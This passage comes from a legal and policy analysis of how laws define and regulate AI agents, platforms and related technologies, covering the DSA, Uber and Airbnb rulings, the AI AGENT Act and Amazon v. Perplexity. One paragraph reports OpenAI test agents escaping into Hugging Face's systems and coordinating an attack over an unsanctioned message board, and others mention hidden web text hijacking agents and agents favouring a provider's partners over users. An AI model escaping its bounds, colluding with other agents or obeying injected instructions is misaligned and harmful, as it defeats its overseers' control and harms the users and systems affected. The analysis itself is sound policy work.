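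The third condition is meant to stop companies from hiding a platform inside another service. Suppose the owner of a busy discussion site bought a small news website, moved the discussions under its articles and called them a comments section. The forum would arguably fail the first condition, since it would be far more important than the news. If the owner had made the articles prominent enough to leave this in doubt, an authority could still ask why the two were combined. This makes intention part of a test that is otherwise about function, but the provider's own account would not settle the matter. An authority could look at the timing of the change, the traffic to each part and whether the forum had worked well by itself.

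A rule for agent infrastructure could need a similar exception. Many ordinary products, such as a calendar that can send invitations, will probably contain a small agent, and legislators may not want to treat the makers of these products like providers of general agent platforms.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This status is for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

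Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that, under the Act's definition, a search engine must let people search "in principle, all websites". They had argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it had access to the web. OpenAI still presented ChatGPT as a chatbot, but adding search had changed the product's legal position. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

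Only some of ChatGPT's users use it to search, and the Act's requirements for the rest of the product are less clear. The Act regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store information that other people provide. It is not obvious that a chatbot does either when it writes an answer from its own model. A feature that let users publish their conversations, however, might make part of it an online platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. Ofcom makes a similar distinction in the UK, where the extra duties apply to ChatGPT Search but not necessarily to everything the chatbot does. The stricter rules can therefore apply to some parts of a conversation and not others, depending on whether the model looks something up.

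### Uber, Airbnb and decisive influence

EU law gives companies some protection against national licensing rules if they provide an "information society service", which is roughly a paid service supplied online at the customer's request. Uber and Airbnb both claimed this protection, arguing that they only connected customers with drivers or hosts. In both cases the Court of Justice of the European Union examined what the company actually did rather than relying on its description of itself.

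In the first case (C-434/15), a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona complained that neither Uber nor the non-professional drivers using its app had the licences that taxis needed. The Court ruled in December 2017 that Uber's app was an integral part of a service whose main component was transport, citing Uber's "decisive influence" over the conditions under which the drivers worked. National governments could therefore regulate Uber as a transport business.

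In the second case (C-390/18), a French association of hotels and other accommodation providers argued that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without a licence. In December 2019 the Court held that Airbnb did provide an information society service. France could not enforce its licensing rule against the company, partly because it had failed to notify the Commission of the rule as EU law required.

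| Fact | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Set at least the maximum fare | Did not set or cap rents, but offered hosts an optional estimate |
| Need for the platform | The non-professional drivers would not have offered rides without the app | Hosts could also use estate agents, classified advertisements or other websites |
| Control over suppliers | Had some control over the quality of cars and the conduct of drivers, and could exclude drivers | Did not select the hosts or the homes |
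| Payment | Collected the fare and passed part of it to the driver | Collected the rent, through a sister company, and passed it to the host after the guest arrived |
| The Court's conclusion | A transport service | An information society service |

Both companies handled customers' money, so a test based on control over funds, like the one for US money transmitters, would not have distinguished them. Airbnb also offered photography, insurance and a rating system, but the Court treated these as additions to its main service of helping people find a place to stay. Control over the price and over who could supply the service seems to have mattered more.

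A later ruling confirms that the industry was not decisive. In 2020 the Court held that Star Taxi App, a Romanian company that connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers, provided an information society service. The company did not set or collect fares or control the quality of the cars, and the drivers already had a business without it.

A platform can improve its legal position by giving up control, as Tornado Cash's developers did when they made its contracts immutable. Uber might have helped its case by letting drivers set their own fares, whereas calling itself a technology company did not help. But giving up control of fares would have hurt its business considerably, since predictable fares are one reason people use Uber. The test is also less certain than a list of features. The Court did not say how many kinds of influence are enough, so a company that recommended prices and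 punished suppliers who ignored them would not know whether it met the test.

### Small forums and graded duties

Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites a government estimate that the UK Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide. Of the 25,000 in the UK, 80% would have fewer than ten employees. Many are volunteers who run hobby forums. In December 2024 the operator of London Fixed Gear and Single Speed, a cycling forum, announced plans to close it because of compliance costs and personal legal risk. Smith argues that a law written with large, algorithm-driven social networks in mind is unlikely to suit most of the services it covers.

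Parliament dealt with part of this problem through exemptions. Schedule 1 to the Act exempts services whose only user content is emails, text messages, one-to-one voice calls, or comments and reviews about the provider's own material. It also exempts internal business tools, such as a company's staff message board. These exemptions resemble the EU's exception for minor features, but they are a fixed list, so no one has to judge how important a feature is. None of them covers a cycling forum, where members mostly discuss one another's posts.

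Supporters of a wide scope reply that the duties vary. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that every service in scope must reduce the risk of illegal activity, have a system for removing illegal content, and protect children if they are likely to use it. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the provider's size and capacity as well as the risk. Only services on Ofcom's register have additional duties, such as those on fraudulent advertising and transparency reports.

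The EU goes further by exempting most companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €10 million from the main duties of online platforms. That would help the cycling forum, but a service's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ofcom's first investigation of an individual provider under the Act, in April 2025, was into a suicide forum. Such a site is far too small for the register, but Ofcom can still act against it because the basic duties apply to services of any size.

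Graded duties make a wide definition much more tolerable, but only if the lowest grade requires little work. A volunteer who runs a forum must still find out whether the Act applies, read the guidance and write a risk assessment, and this work does not shrink much with the size of the forum. A short standard form for low-risk services would probably help small forums more than another exemption.

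A broad duty also leaves a lot to the regulator. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), former minister Jeremy Wright defended the Act's general duty of care, arguing that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. But Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the approach, observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as taking down content and checking ages. The committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. Wright thought this might mean that harms were multiplying as fast as services dealt with them.

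The government's planned ban on social media for under-16s uses a narrower definition. Smith quotes a minister as saying that the ban will apply to user-to-user platforms "whose purpose is to enable online interaction", and which let users post material and have an algorithm. The purpose requirement should exclude many services that merely have a comment box or chat function, but it also gives providers a reason to argue about what their product is for. The Culture Secretary has already suggested that the ban might extend to online marketplaces with messaging.

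## Laws and proposals written for AI agents

The most detailed US bill on AI agents covers an agent based on its role as a user's representative on a large online platform, not on its abilities. A US appeals court has had to decide whether the user or the provider is acting when an agent visits a website. Several researchers would base rules more directly on an agent's abilities, but that would require observing things that are often hard to see from outside. UK regulators think existing law already covers most agents.

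### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. He is the only sponsor, and the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it, and the firm expects the text to change.

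The June draft of the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let users of large online platforms appoint an agent to manage their purchases, posts, interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user". This "right of delegation" would apply to platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The bill is largely about competition. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping agents and has tried to keep another company's agent out of its store.

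The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks. It could refuse an agent that failed its security standards, but would have to report each refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could overrule it.

### Covered by role, not by power

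The draft covers "custodial user agents". It defines one as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition does not mention payments, code execution or any other power, or artificial intelligence, which the draft defines elsewhere.

The table applies the definition to some examples.

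| Agent | Custodial user agent under the June draft? |
|---|---|
| A shopping assistant that a user authorises to buy things from a very large online store | Yes |
| A simple script that checks delivery dates at the same store for its user | Probably, though it cannot spend anything |
| An agent that pays a company's suppliers through their own small websites | No, because it deals with no large platform |
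| A research agent that can run code and start other agents, but has no account on a large platform | No |
| A shopping assistant whose authority the user cannot limit or withdraw | Arguably not, because its authority is neither limited nor revocable |

The last example shows a weakness in the draft, which makes transparency and revocability part of the definition of a custodial user agent. The provider of a secretive agent could therefore argue that its product falls outside the definition and has none of the duties. The FTC would probably resist that reading, and a platform could deny the agent access to the interface. It would still be safer to define the agent by its role alone and require transparency and revocability as duties.

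The duties apply to any custodial user agent, whether or not its provider has registered with the FTC. But the provider must register before its agent may use a platform's interface, and the platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered. The FTC could allow providers to register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. "Provider" includes a person who runs an agent only for personal use, so the author of the delivery-date script would apparently have to register too.

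In practice, a provider may have more choice than this suggests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. The bill envisages a separate "door" for agents, but a provider that did not want to register could try to keep using the platform through the user's browser.

An agent's powers are a secondary consideration in the scheme. The FTC could set special terms for particular commercial settings, including how much access an agent may have, based on the risks to privacy, money and personal safety. In a summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) also justifies the duties by what agents can access, arguing that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". But the bill would not cover an agent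 with the same access that never deals with a large platform.

### Duties of loyalty, and how to check them

A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must put another person's interests first. Under the June draft, a custodial user agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must take the care a prudent person would, protect the user's data, use that data only for the delegated service, and keep real-time records that the user can inspect. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

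One duty directly affects orchestration layers, which often pass work between agents. An agent may not transfer its authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent then has the same duties as the first. For example, before a travel assistant could authorize an airline's agent to change a booking, the user would have to approve that transfer. A general clause in the terms of service would not be specific enough.

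The draft places the duties on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by them is treated as the provider's own violation for enforcement purposes. The consequences of a single disastrous purchase are less clear. When the FTC imposes a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault in a popular agent could be extremely expensive.

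Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. A log can show that an agent chose one hotel over another but not reliably why, because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not match what produced the choice. Users also want several things at once, such as a low price and a quiet street, and may never state them. If an agent books a hotel belonging to its provider's partner, it may have misjudged the user's taste or favoured the partner, and the log could look the same in both cases.

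Goodman does not consider this fatal, because a law can push an industry to develop better auditing. She also worries about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and an agency that decides which AI agents may operate would be likely to attract political pressure.

Davis Wright Tremaine gives a more ordinary example, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than the user expected. The bill does not determine whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss, or when an agent can legally bind its user. The June draft leaves these questions to a group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on harm from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

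### Who "accesses" a website: Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity offers a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, which the browser carries out. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, but Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

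Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant away from customers' Amazon accounts until the case was decided.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), Judge Milan Smith concluded that Amazon is unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed its computers. He reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon's website with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not itself gain access, because "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

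Perplexity had told the court that the Assistant was like Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant at every step. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Judge Smith noted that the earlier decision had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

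The court also worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who switched on the Assistant might have helped it commit a crime. Judge Smith doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution, and courts interpret genuinely ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

The holding is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for the Assistant's conduct, or whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself gain entry. According to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's argument that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability" to set terms for powerful agents entering their secure systems.

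Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) concludes that developers face less risk under the hacking law if the user's device remains the point of contact with the website than if the agent contacts it directly. A court could therefore treat ChatGPT Agent, whose browser runs on a hosted virtual computer, differently from Comet, whose browser runs on the user's device, even if both could fill the same basket and pay with the same card.

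A provider could respond by moving the browser from its own servers to the user's laptop. Unlike changing a description, this would take engineering work, and the agent would have to stop whenever the user closed the laptop. But the agent could otherwise keep the same affordances and have the same effect on the website. Where the browser runs is therefore a reasonable guide to who entered a computer, but it reveals little about how much harm the agent can do there.

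It is also unclear how much a provider can do before it becomes the legally relevant actor. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better law than the order it replaced. In comments on the post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, calls the line undefined and "currently invisible". He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, although the brokers apparently operated the software themselves. He adds that if the user is the one who gains access, Amazon's remaining claims may be against its own customers.

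### Measuring agency itself

Neither the bill nor the ruling depends on how capable an agent is. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators measure and limit agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. They divide it into three dimensions:

- *preference rigidity*, or how firmly a system keeps its preferences when someone tries to change them;
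- *independent operation*, or how far it acts without human involvement;
- *goal persistence*, or how long it keeps pursuing a goal.

If a hotel declined the user's card, an AI travel agent with high goal persistence might try a second card and then a different booking site, while one with low persistence would stop and ask.

Boddy and Joseph would measure these dimensions inside the model, using a technique called representation engineering. Researchers give a model contrasting examples, such as text about persisting and text about giving up, and record the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each one. They then look for a pattern in those numbers that separates the two sets. The strength of that pattern in later use measures the trait, and engineers can weaken the pattern to reduce the trait. A regulator could then require tests, limit scores in particular fields such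 as finance, and set a maximum score for all agents. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

Only someone with access to the model's internal computations can make these measurements. OpenAI could make them for its own models or let an outside evaluator do so. A company that builds an agent platform on a rented OpenAI model could not, and neither could a regulator with access only to the platform.

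A more serious objection is that much of an agent's persistence may come from the software around the model. An orchestration layer can repeat the goal at every step and restart the model whenever it stops before finishing, so an unchanged model with a low score could become part of a very persistent agent. Testing the whole agent's behaviour would avoid this, but the results would depend on which tasks the testers chose and which tools they connected. A score for agency also leaves out what the agent has access to. An agent with little persistence and access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a very persistent one that can only read the news.

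### Authorising tasks in the orchestration layer

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, would instead move oversight to the orchestration layer, which proposed tool calls already pass through before they run, and authorise tasks there under a traffic-light scheme. In a simple version, the agent could carry out green tasks alone, would need a person's approval for amber tasks, and could not carry out red ones. Searching for hotels might be green, paying for one amber, and changing the agent's own permissions red.

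The company that runs the orchestration layer would have to observe each proposed action, the values in it and the account it affects. An auditor or regulator could then compare the logs with the rules without access to the model's internal computations, so compliance would be much easier to supervise than under a limit on agency. The rules would also treat a travel assistant and a recruitment assistant the same way if they proposed the same payment.

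The main difficulty is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful task. An agent that reads a customer's email and then fills in a public web form might take two green actions that together could publish the customer's medical history. Code execution is harder still, because the orchestration layer may detect only one request to run a program, even if the program contacts 50 websites. The operator could restrict the program's network access. It could also classify all code as amber, but people who must approve hundreds of actions a day will soon approve them without reading them.

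If the provider assigns the colours, it can classify "send payment" as green as easily as it can rename a product. If a regulator assigns them, it needs a common description of tasks that works across thousands of tools, and must keep it up to date. A regulator could perhaps begin with a short list of actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, and leave the rest to providers.

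### Starting from a list of actions

In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider starts its compliance work by listing the actions its agent can take in the outside world, then works out which laws may apply to each one. For example, an agent that emails job applicants handles personal data, so data protection law applies whatever the provider thinks about the AI Act. This method does not need a new statute. The company considers the agent's tools before its marketing category.

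The provider has to identify every connected system, the agent's permissions in it, and the people its actions could affect. An authority could check this against the product's connectors and logs. This would expose some relabelling, because a provider would struggle to explain why a "travel assistant" is connected to a database of job applicants.

But a complete list may be impossible for a general agent, because tool servers can change what they offer and customers can add connectors the provider has never seen. A browser is one tool in the inventory but lets an agent do almost anything a person can do on the web. The provider could list broad types of action instead, such as "submits forms on any website", but would then have to consider nearly every law. The inventory also cannot replace purpose where the law depends on purpose. Reading a CV and writing a short assessment may be ordinary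 office help or high-risk recruitment under the AI Act, depending on the purpose.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which links an agent's features to particular risks and controls. The framework covers risks that arise from a system's components, design and capabilities. An organisation identifies what its agent can do, such as run code or change files, considers what could go wrong with each ability, and chooses technical controls to match. For an agent that browses the web, one risk is that hidden text on a page will hijack it, and one possible control is to deny it access to passwords.

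This framework is meant for organisations that govern their own agents, so they do the observing themselves. They can fit the controls to their own systems, but they also judge their own work. A legislator who made such a framework compulsory would need outside tests of whether the controls worked. Otherwise a company could match every capability to a control on paper and still run an unsafe agent.

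Both approaches depend on the organisation knowing what its agent can do. The escape of OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face's systems showed that this knowledge can be badly incomplete. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 carried out the attack. An inventory based on the intended design would have omitted the message board and the route out. To find them, testers would have had to look for actions nobody had meant to allow.

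### Relying on existing law

Others doubt that agents need their own law. On this view, most legal duties concern conduct, and the law treats a person who breaks it with software the same as one who breaks it by hand. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race is liable for discrimination whether a manager, a spreadsheet or an agent chose whom to reject. Such a rule doesn't need to define an agent, so a provider can't escape it by changing a product's name, design or spending limit.

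UK regulators have moved some way in this direction. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. The paper describes agents by what they do, which is to assess goals, plan work and carry out actions that affect the outside world. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the paper also sets out five levels of autonomy, from a reactive tool to a system that needs little human input. These levels help regulators think about risk but do not determine which agents the law covers, because all four regulators agree that existing UK frameworks already cover most agents.

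The CMA has advised businesses that consumer protection law applies to their AI agents in the same way as to human staff (Cripps, *Agentic AI and consumers*, 2026). A shop whose agent misleads a customer about a refund therefore could not escape liability by blaming the software. Holding the shop responsible works well because it chose the agent, deals with the customer and is easy to identify.

Existing law can also be effective where one statute does not apply. The Ninth Circuit expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ won an important ruling under the hacking law, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban.

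The argument is weaker for agent infrastructure, because several companies and the user may all contribute to one action. Suppose a hidden instruction on a website makes an agent buy the wrong goods. The user gave a lawful instruction, the model's developer did not choose the tools, the platform followed its permissions, and the website's author may be impossible to find. Davis Wright Tremaine note that existing rules on unauthorised transactions and consumer payments offer only partial analogies for such cases. A court could still decide who pays, but the user would be unlikely to sue over a $200 purchase.

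MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises an April blog post in which the UK forum warned that agents blur liability, consent and user control. Companies had asked the forum for better coordination between regulators and for rules based on outcomes and tied to levels of autonomy. These concerns are compatible with the March paper, since a law can cover an agent even if regulators struggle to discover what the agent did or which company was responsible. A narrow duty on platforms to keep records of their agents' actions would help regulators find this out, and would not require settling the harder question of what an agent is for.

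## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases differ most in what a company must change to escape the rule and in how many harmless products the rule covers.

| Case | What the test depends on | How a company can avoid it | Whom it may cover by mistake | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The use stated in the provider's manuals, contracts and marketing | Exclude the listed uses in every document | General office tools whose makers set no clear limits | Anyone who can read the documents |
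| US money transmission | Power to move customers' funds | Give up the keys or make the contract immutable | Developers with an emergency key they never use | Anyone, for public contracts; an examiner, for private keys |
| US trading interfaces | Which broker-like functions the software performs | Leave the choice of trades to another company's agent | Apps that truthfully call a route the "best price" | Officials with access to the code and contracts |
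| US controls on AI chips | Peak performance and performance density | Build a slightly weaker chip | Hospitals and other harmless buyers | A laboratory that has the chip |
| Controls on hacking tools | What the maker specially designed the tool to do | Publish the tool, or write misleading design notes from the start | Penetration testers and researchers | A specialist with the code and design records |
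| US copyright law on copying tools | Substantial lawful uses, and evidence that the company promoted infringement | Advertise blandly and write little down | Makers of lawful tools who publish one careless advertisement | A court that can demand internal messages |
| UK Online Safety Act | Whether users can come across one another's content | Switch off sharing | Small hobby forums | Anyone with an account |
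| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Whether an agent represents a user on a very large platform | Work through the user's own browser | The author of a script that checks delivery dates | The platform and the Federal Trade Commission |

### Four properties of a test

No test does well on all four properties that a legislator can use to compare them: how hard it is to change the tested feature while keeping the harmful capability, how closely the feature tracks harm, how many harmless products share it, and how easily an outsider can verify it.

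The cases differ in how hard it is for a company to change the feature that the rule depends on. An AI provider that rewrites its manual loses only the customers who wanted the excluded use. Nvidia had to make and sell another chip, and Uber would have had to stop setting fares. However hard the change is, the rule has worked if a company can escape it only by removing the harmful capability.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from farming. EU legislation on genetically modified organisms targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial traits. Those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covers.

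Escaping a law can be even easier. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which collects cases of technology laws that missed their aims, describes a 1992 US law that put royalties on digital music recorders and was obsolete within six years. Its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court therefore held that an early MP3 player was exempt, and admitted that any maker could now avoid the royalties by passing the music through a computer.

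The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system in which each one's output influences decisions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A provider therefore could not easily avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a recruitment agent into a CV reader, a note-taker and a ranking tool and arguing that each does only a narrow task.

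The cases differ in how closely the regulated feature tracks harm. Control over funds shows fairly well who could steal them, but less well who helps launder them. The link between a feature and harm can also weaken over time. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet limits of this kind stayed in force until 2006.

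A rule can also cover harmless products that share the feature it targets. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, but its definition was so broad that it technically covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and start again. Rules about use can be just as broad. A Texas bill covered AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, credit and other services. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that under this bill a business might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

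The tests differ in how easily an outsider can verify them. Anyone can open an account and see whether a website lets users message each other, but finding out what Grokster's executives intended took a lawsuit. Some tests also discourage companies from studying their own products. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties.

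The first two properties are connected, because a feature that tracks harm well before a law passes may stop doing so once companies have a reason to change it. Most companies that sell recruitment tools say openly that the tools are for recruitment, partly because this attracts customers. If saying so brings legal burdens, some of them will stop. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* makes the same point about AI benchmarks, and criticises the usual response of replacing each measure that stops working with another. A legislator should therefore judge a test by how well it would work after companies have adapted to it, which is much harder to estimate.

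### Few tests stay pure

Most of these laws began with one kind of test and later added parts of another. Which parts were added depended on the mistakes in the first version.

Officials added questions about purpose when the first version of a rule covered too many harmless products. The 2023 chip rule exempts some chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and the control on hacking tools now has exceptions for people who share information to fix flaws. The UK government has also included a purpose requirement in its planned social media ban for under-16s.

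When the first version of a rule let harmful products through, lawmakers or courts widened it. The EU AI Act's high-risk test relies on purpose, but its 2026 ban on tools for fake intimate images also depends on capability and safeguards. In copyright law, the Supreme Court protected the maker of a tool with lawful uses in 1984, then added liability for promoting infringement in 2005. A Senate committee similarly added an exception for criminal intent to the proposed protection for cryptocurrency developers.

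The other two cases mixed the two approaches from the start. The SEC staff list functions that a trading interface may perform, but define the interface partly as software "designed to assist users", as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Covered User Interfaces* (2026). The AI AGENT Act covers agents by role but would let the Federal Trade Commission adjust their terms of access based on risk.

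This history is some evidence that neither purpose nor mechanism is enough alone, but it is not proof, since lawmakers also add exceptions in response to industry lobbying.

### Precise rules and open standards

A law can be precise or open whether it concerns purpose or mechanism. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a precise rule, and "drive safely" is an open standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterward.

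| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based | The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses | Intent to promote infringement, in *Grokster* |
| Mechanism-based | Performance limits for AI chips | "Decisive influence" over a service, in the Uber case |

Some complaints about mechanism-based laws are about their precision rather than their focus on mechanism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that laws cover too much or too little mainly because they are rule-like. Technical laws tend to be rules because engineers often express specifications in numbers. A performance limit of 4,800 does not cover a useful chip that scores 4,799. The Uber test had no such threshold for a company to stay just below, but it was also much harder for Uber to predict.

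Kaplow compares rules and standards by who pays to work out what the law requires, and how often. A rule costs more to write because officials must study the subject first, but a standard costs more to use because every company needs advice on what a court might decide and every court must start from the facts. If a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but saves $4,000 each time a company applies it, it recovers its extra cost after 500 decisions. Companies are also more likely to obey a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

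Precise rules suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way. A chipmaker may ship the same product thousands of times, so it makes sense for officials to decide its status once. Standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Few companies behave like Grokster, and a rule listing its particular advertisements and emails would have been useless against the next company that did.

The speed of technical change can also affect the result, because a rule may become outdated before it has done enough good to justify the work of writing it. Regulators can respond by updating rules faster. After Nvidia redesigned its chips, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait and put new limits into effect within about a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that if companies designed another chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." An agency can update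 rules this quickly only if it has the legal power and enough technical staff, and companies then lose some of the certainty the rule was supposed to give them.

The other consideration is whether harm can be repaired. A court can order a company to refund a bad purchase, but a judgment years later does little for the victims of a catastrophe, or for anyone harmed by a company that cannot pay. This is one reason Wang and colleagues, who generally prefer laws about applications and consequences, still accept technical tests as a last resort. They accept them only when a law about consequences would be impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

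*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests a compromise in which a precise rule states its purpose and is regularly reviewed to check that it still serves it. Under this approach, a court might have read the 1992 recording law more broadly. However, there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality.

### An invented example

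In a hypothetical market of 1,000 agent platforms, 50 are harmful. A broad mechanism test covers every platform that can spend money and send messages without approval, while a narrow purpose test covers every platform whose provider states a risky use. In this example, logging agents' actions costs a platform $2,000 a year and a licence costs $200,000.

| | Mechanism test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|
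| Harmful platforms covered | 48 | 20 |
| Harmful platforms missed | 2 | 30 |
| Harmless platforms covered | 600 | 40 |
| Share of covered platforms that are harmful | 7% | 33% |
| Total cost if each must keep a log | $1.3 million | $120,000 |
| Total cost if each needs a licence | $130 million | $12 million |

About a third of the platforms the purpose test covers are harmful, compared with about one in 14 of those the mechanism test covers. But the purpose test misses 30 of the 50 harmful platforms. Which test is better also depends on what the law requires of the platforms it covers.

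The mechanism test would cover 588 more platforms, of which 28, or one in 21, are harmful. Requiring only logs would cost $42,000 for each additional harmful platform covered, which would be worth paying if the logs helped to prevent one moderately large fraud at each of them. Requiring licences would cost $4.2 million for each. A licence would presumably prevent more harm than a log, but it would have to prevent 100 times as much to justify the wider test equally well.

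A legislator could also attach a different duty to each test. If the 648 platforms covered by the mechanism test had to keep logs and the 60 covered by the purpose test needed licences, the total cost would be about $13.3 million. Investigators would have records from 48 of the harmful platforms, although most of those would still operate without a licence.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 300 of the 1,000 platforms were harmful and both tests kept the same error rates, about 39% of the platforms covered by the mechanism test would be harmful, and licensing them all would look much more reasonable. The purpose test could also become less accurate after the law took effect. If 10 of the 20 harmful platforms it covered rewrote their documents and no others did, only 20% of the platforms it still covered would be harmful, and it would miss 40 of the 50 harmful platforms. A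 mechanism test could deteriorate in the same way if providers could easily add a nominal approval step.

### Regulating the company instead of the product

A law can avoid classifying products by covering companies instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this for the most advanced AI. Their sample text covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. The law could require anything from public disclosures to intensive inspection.

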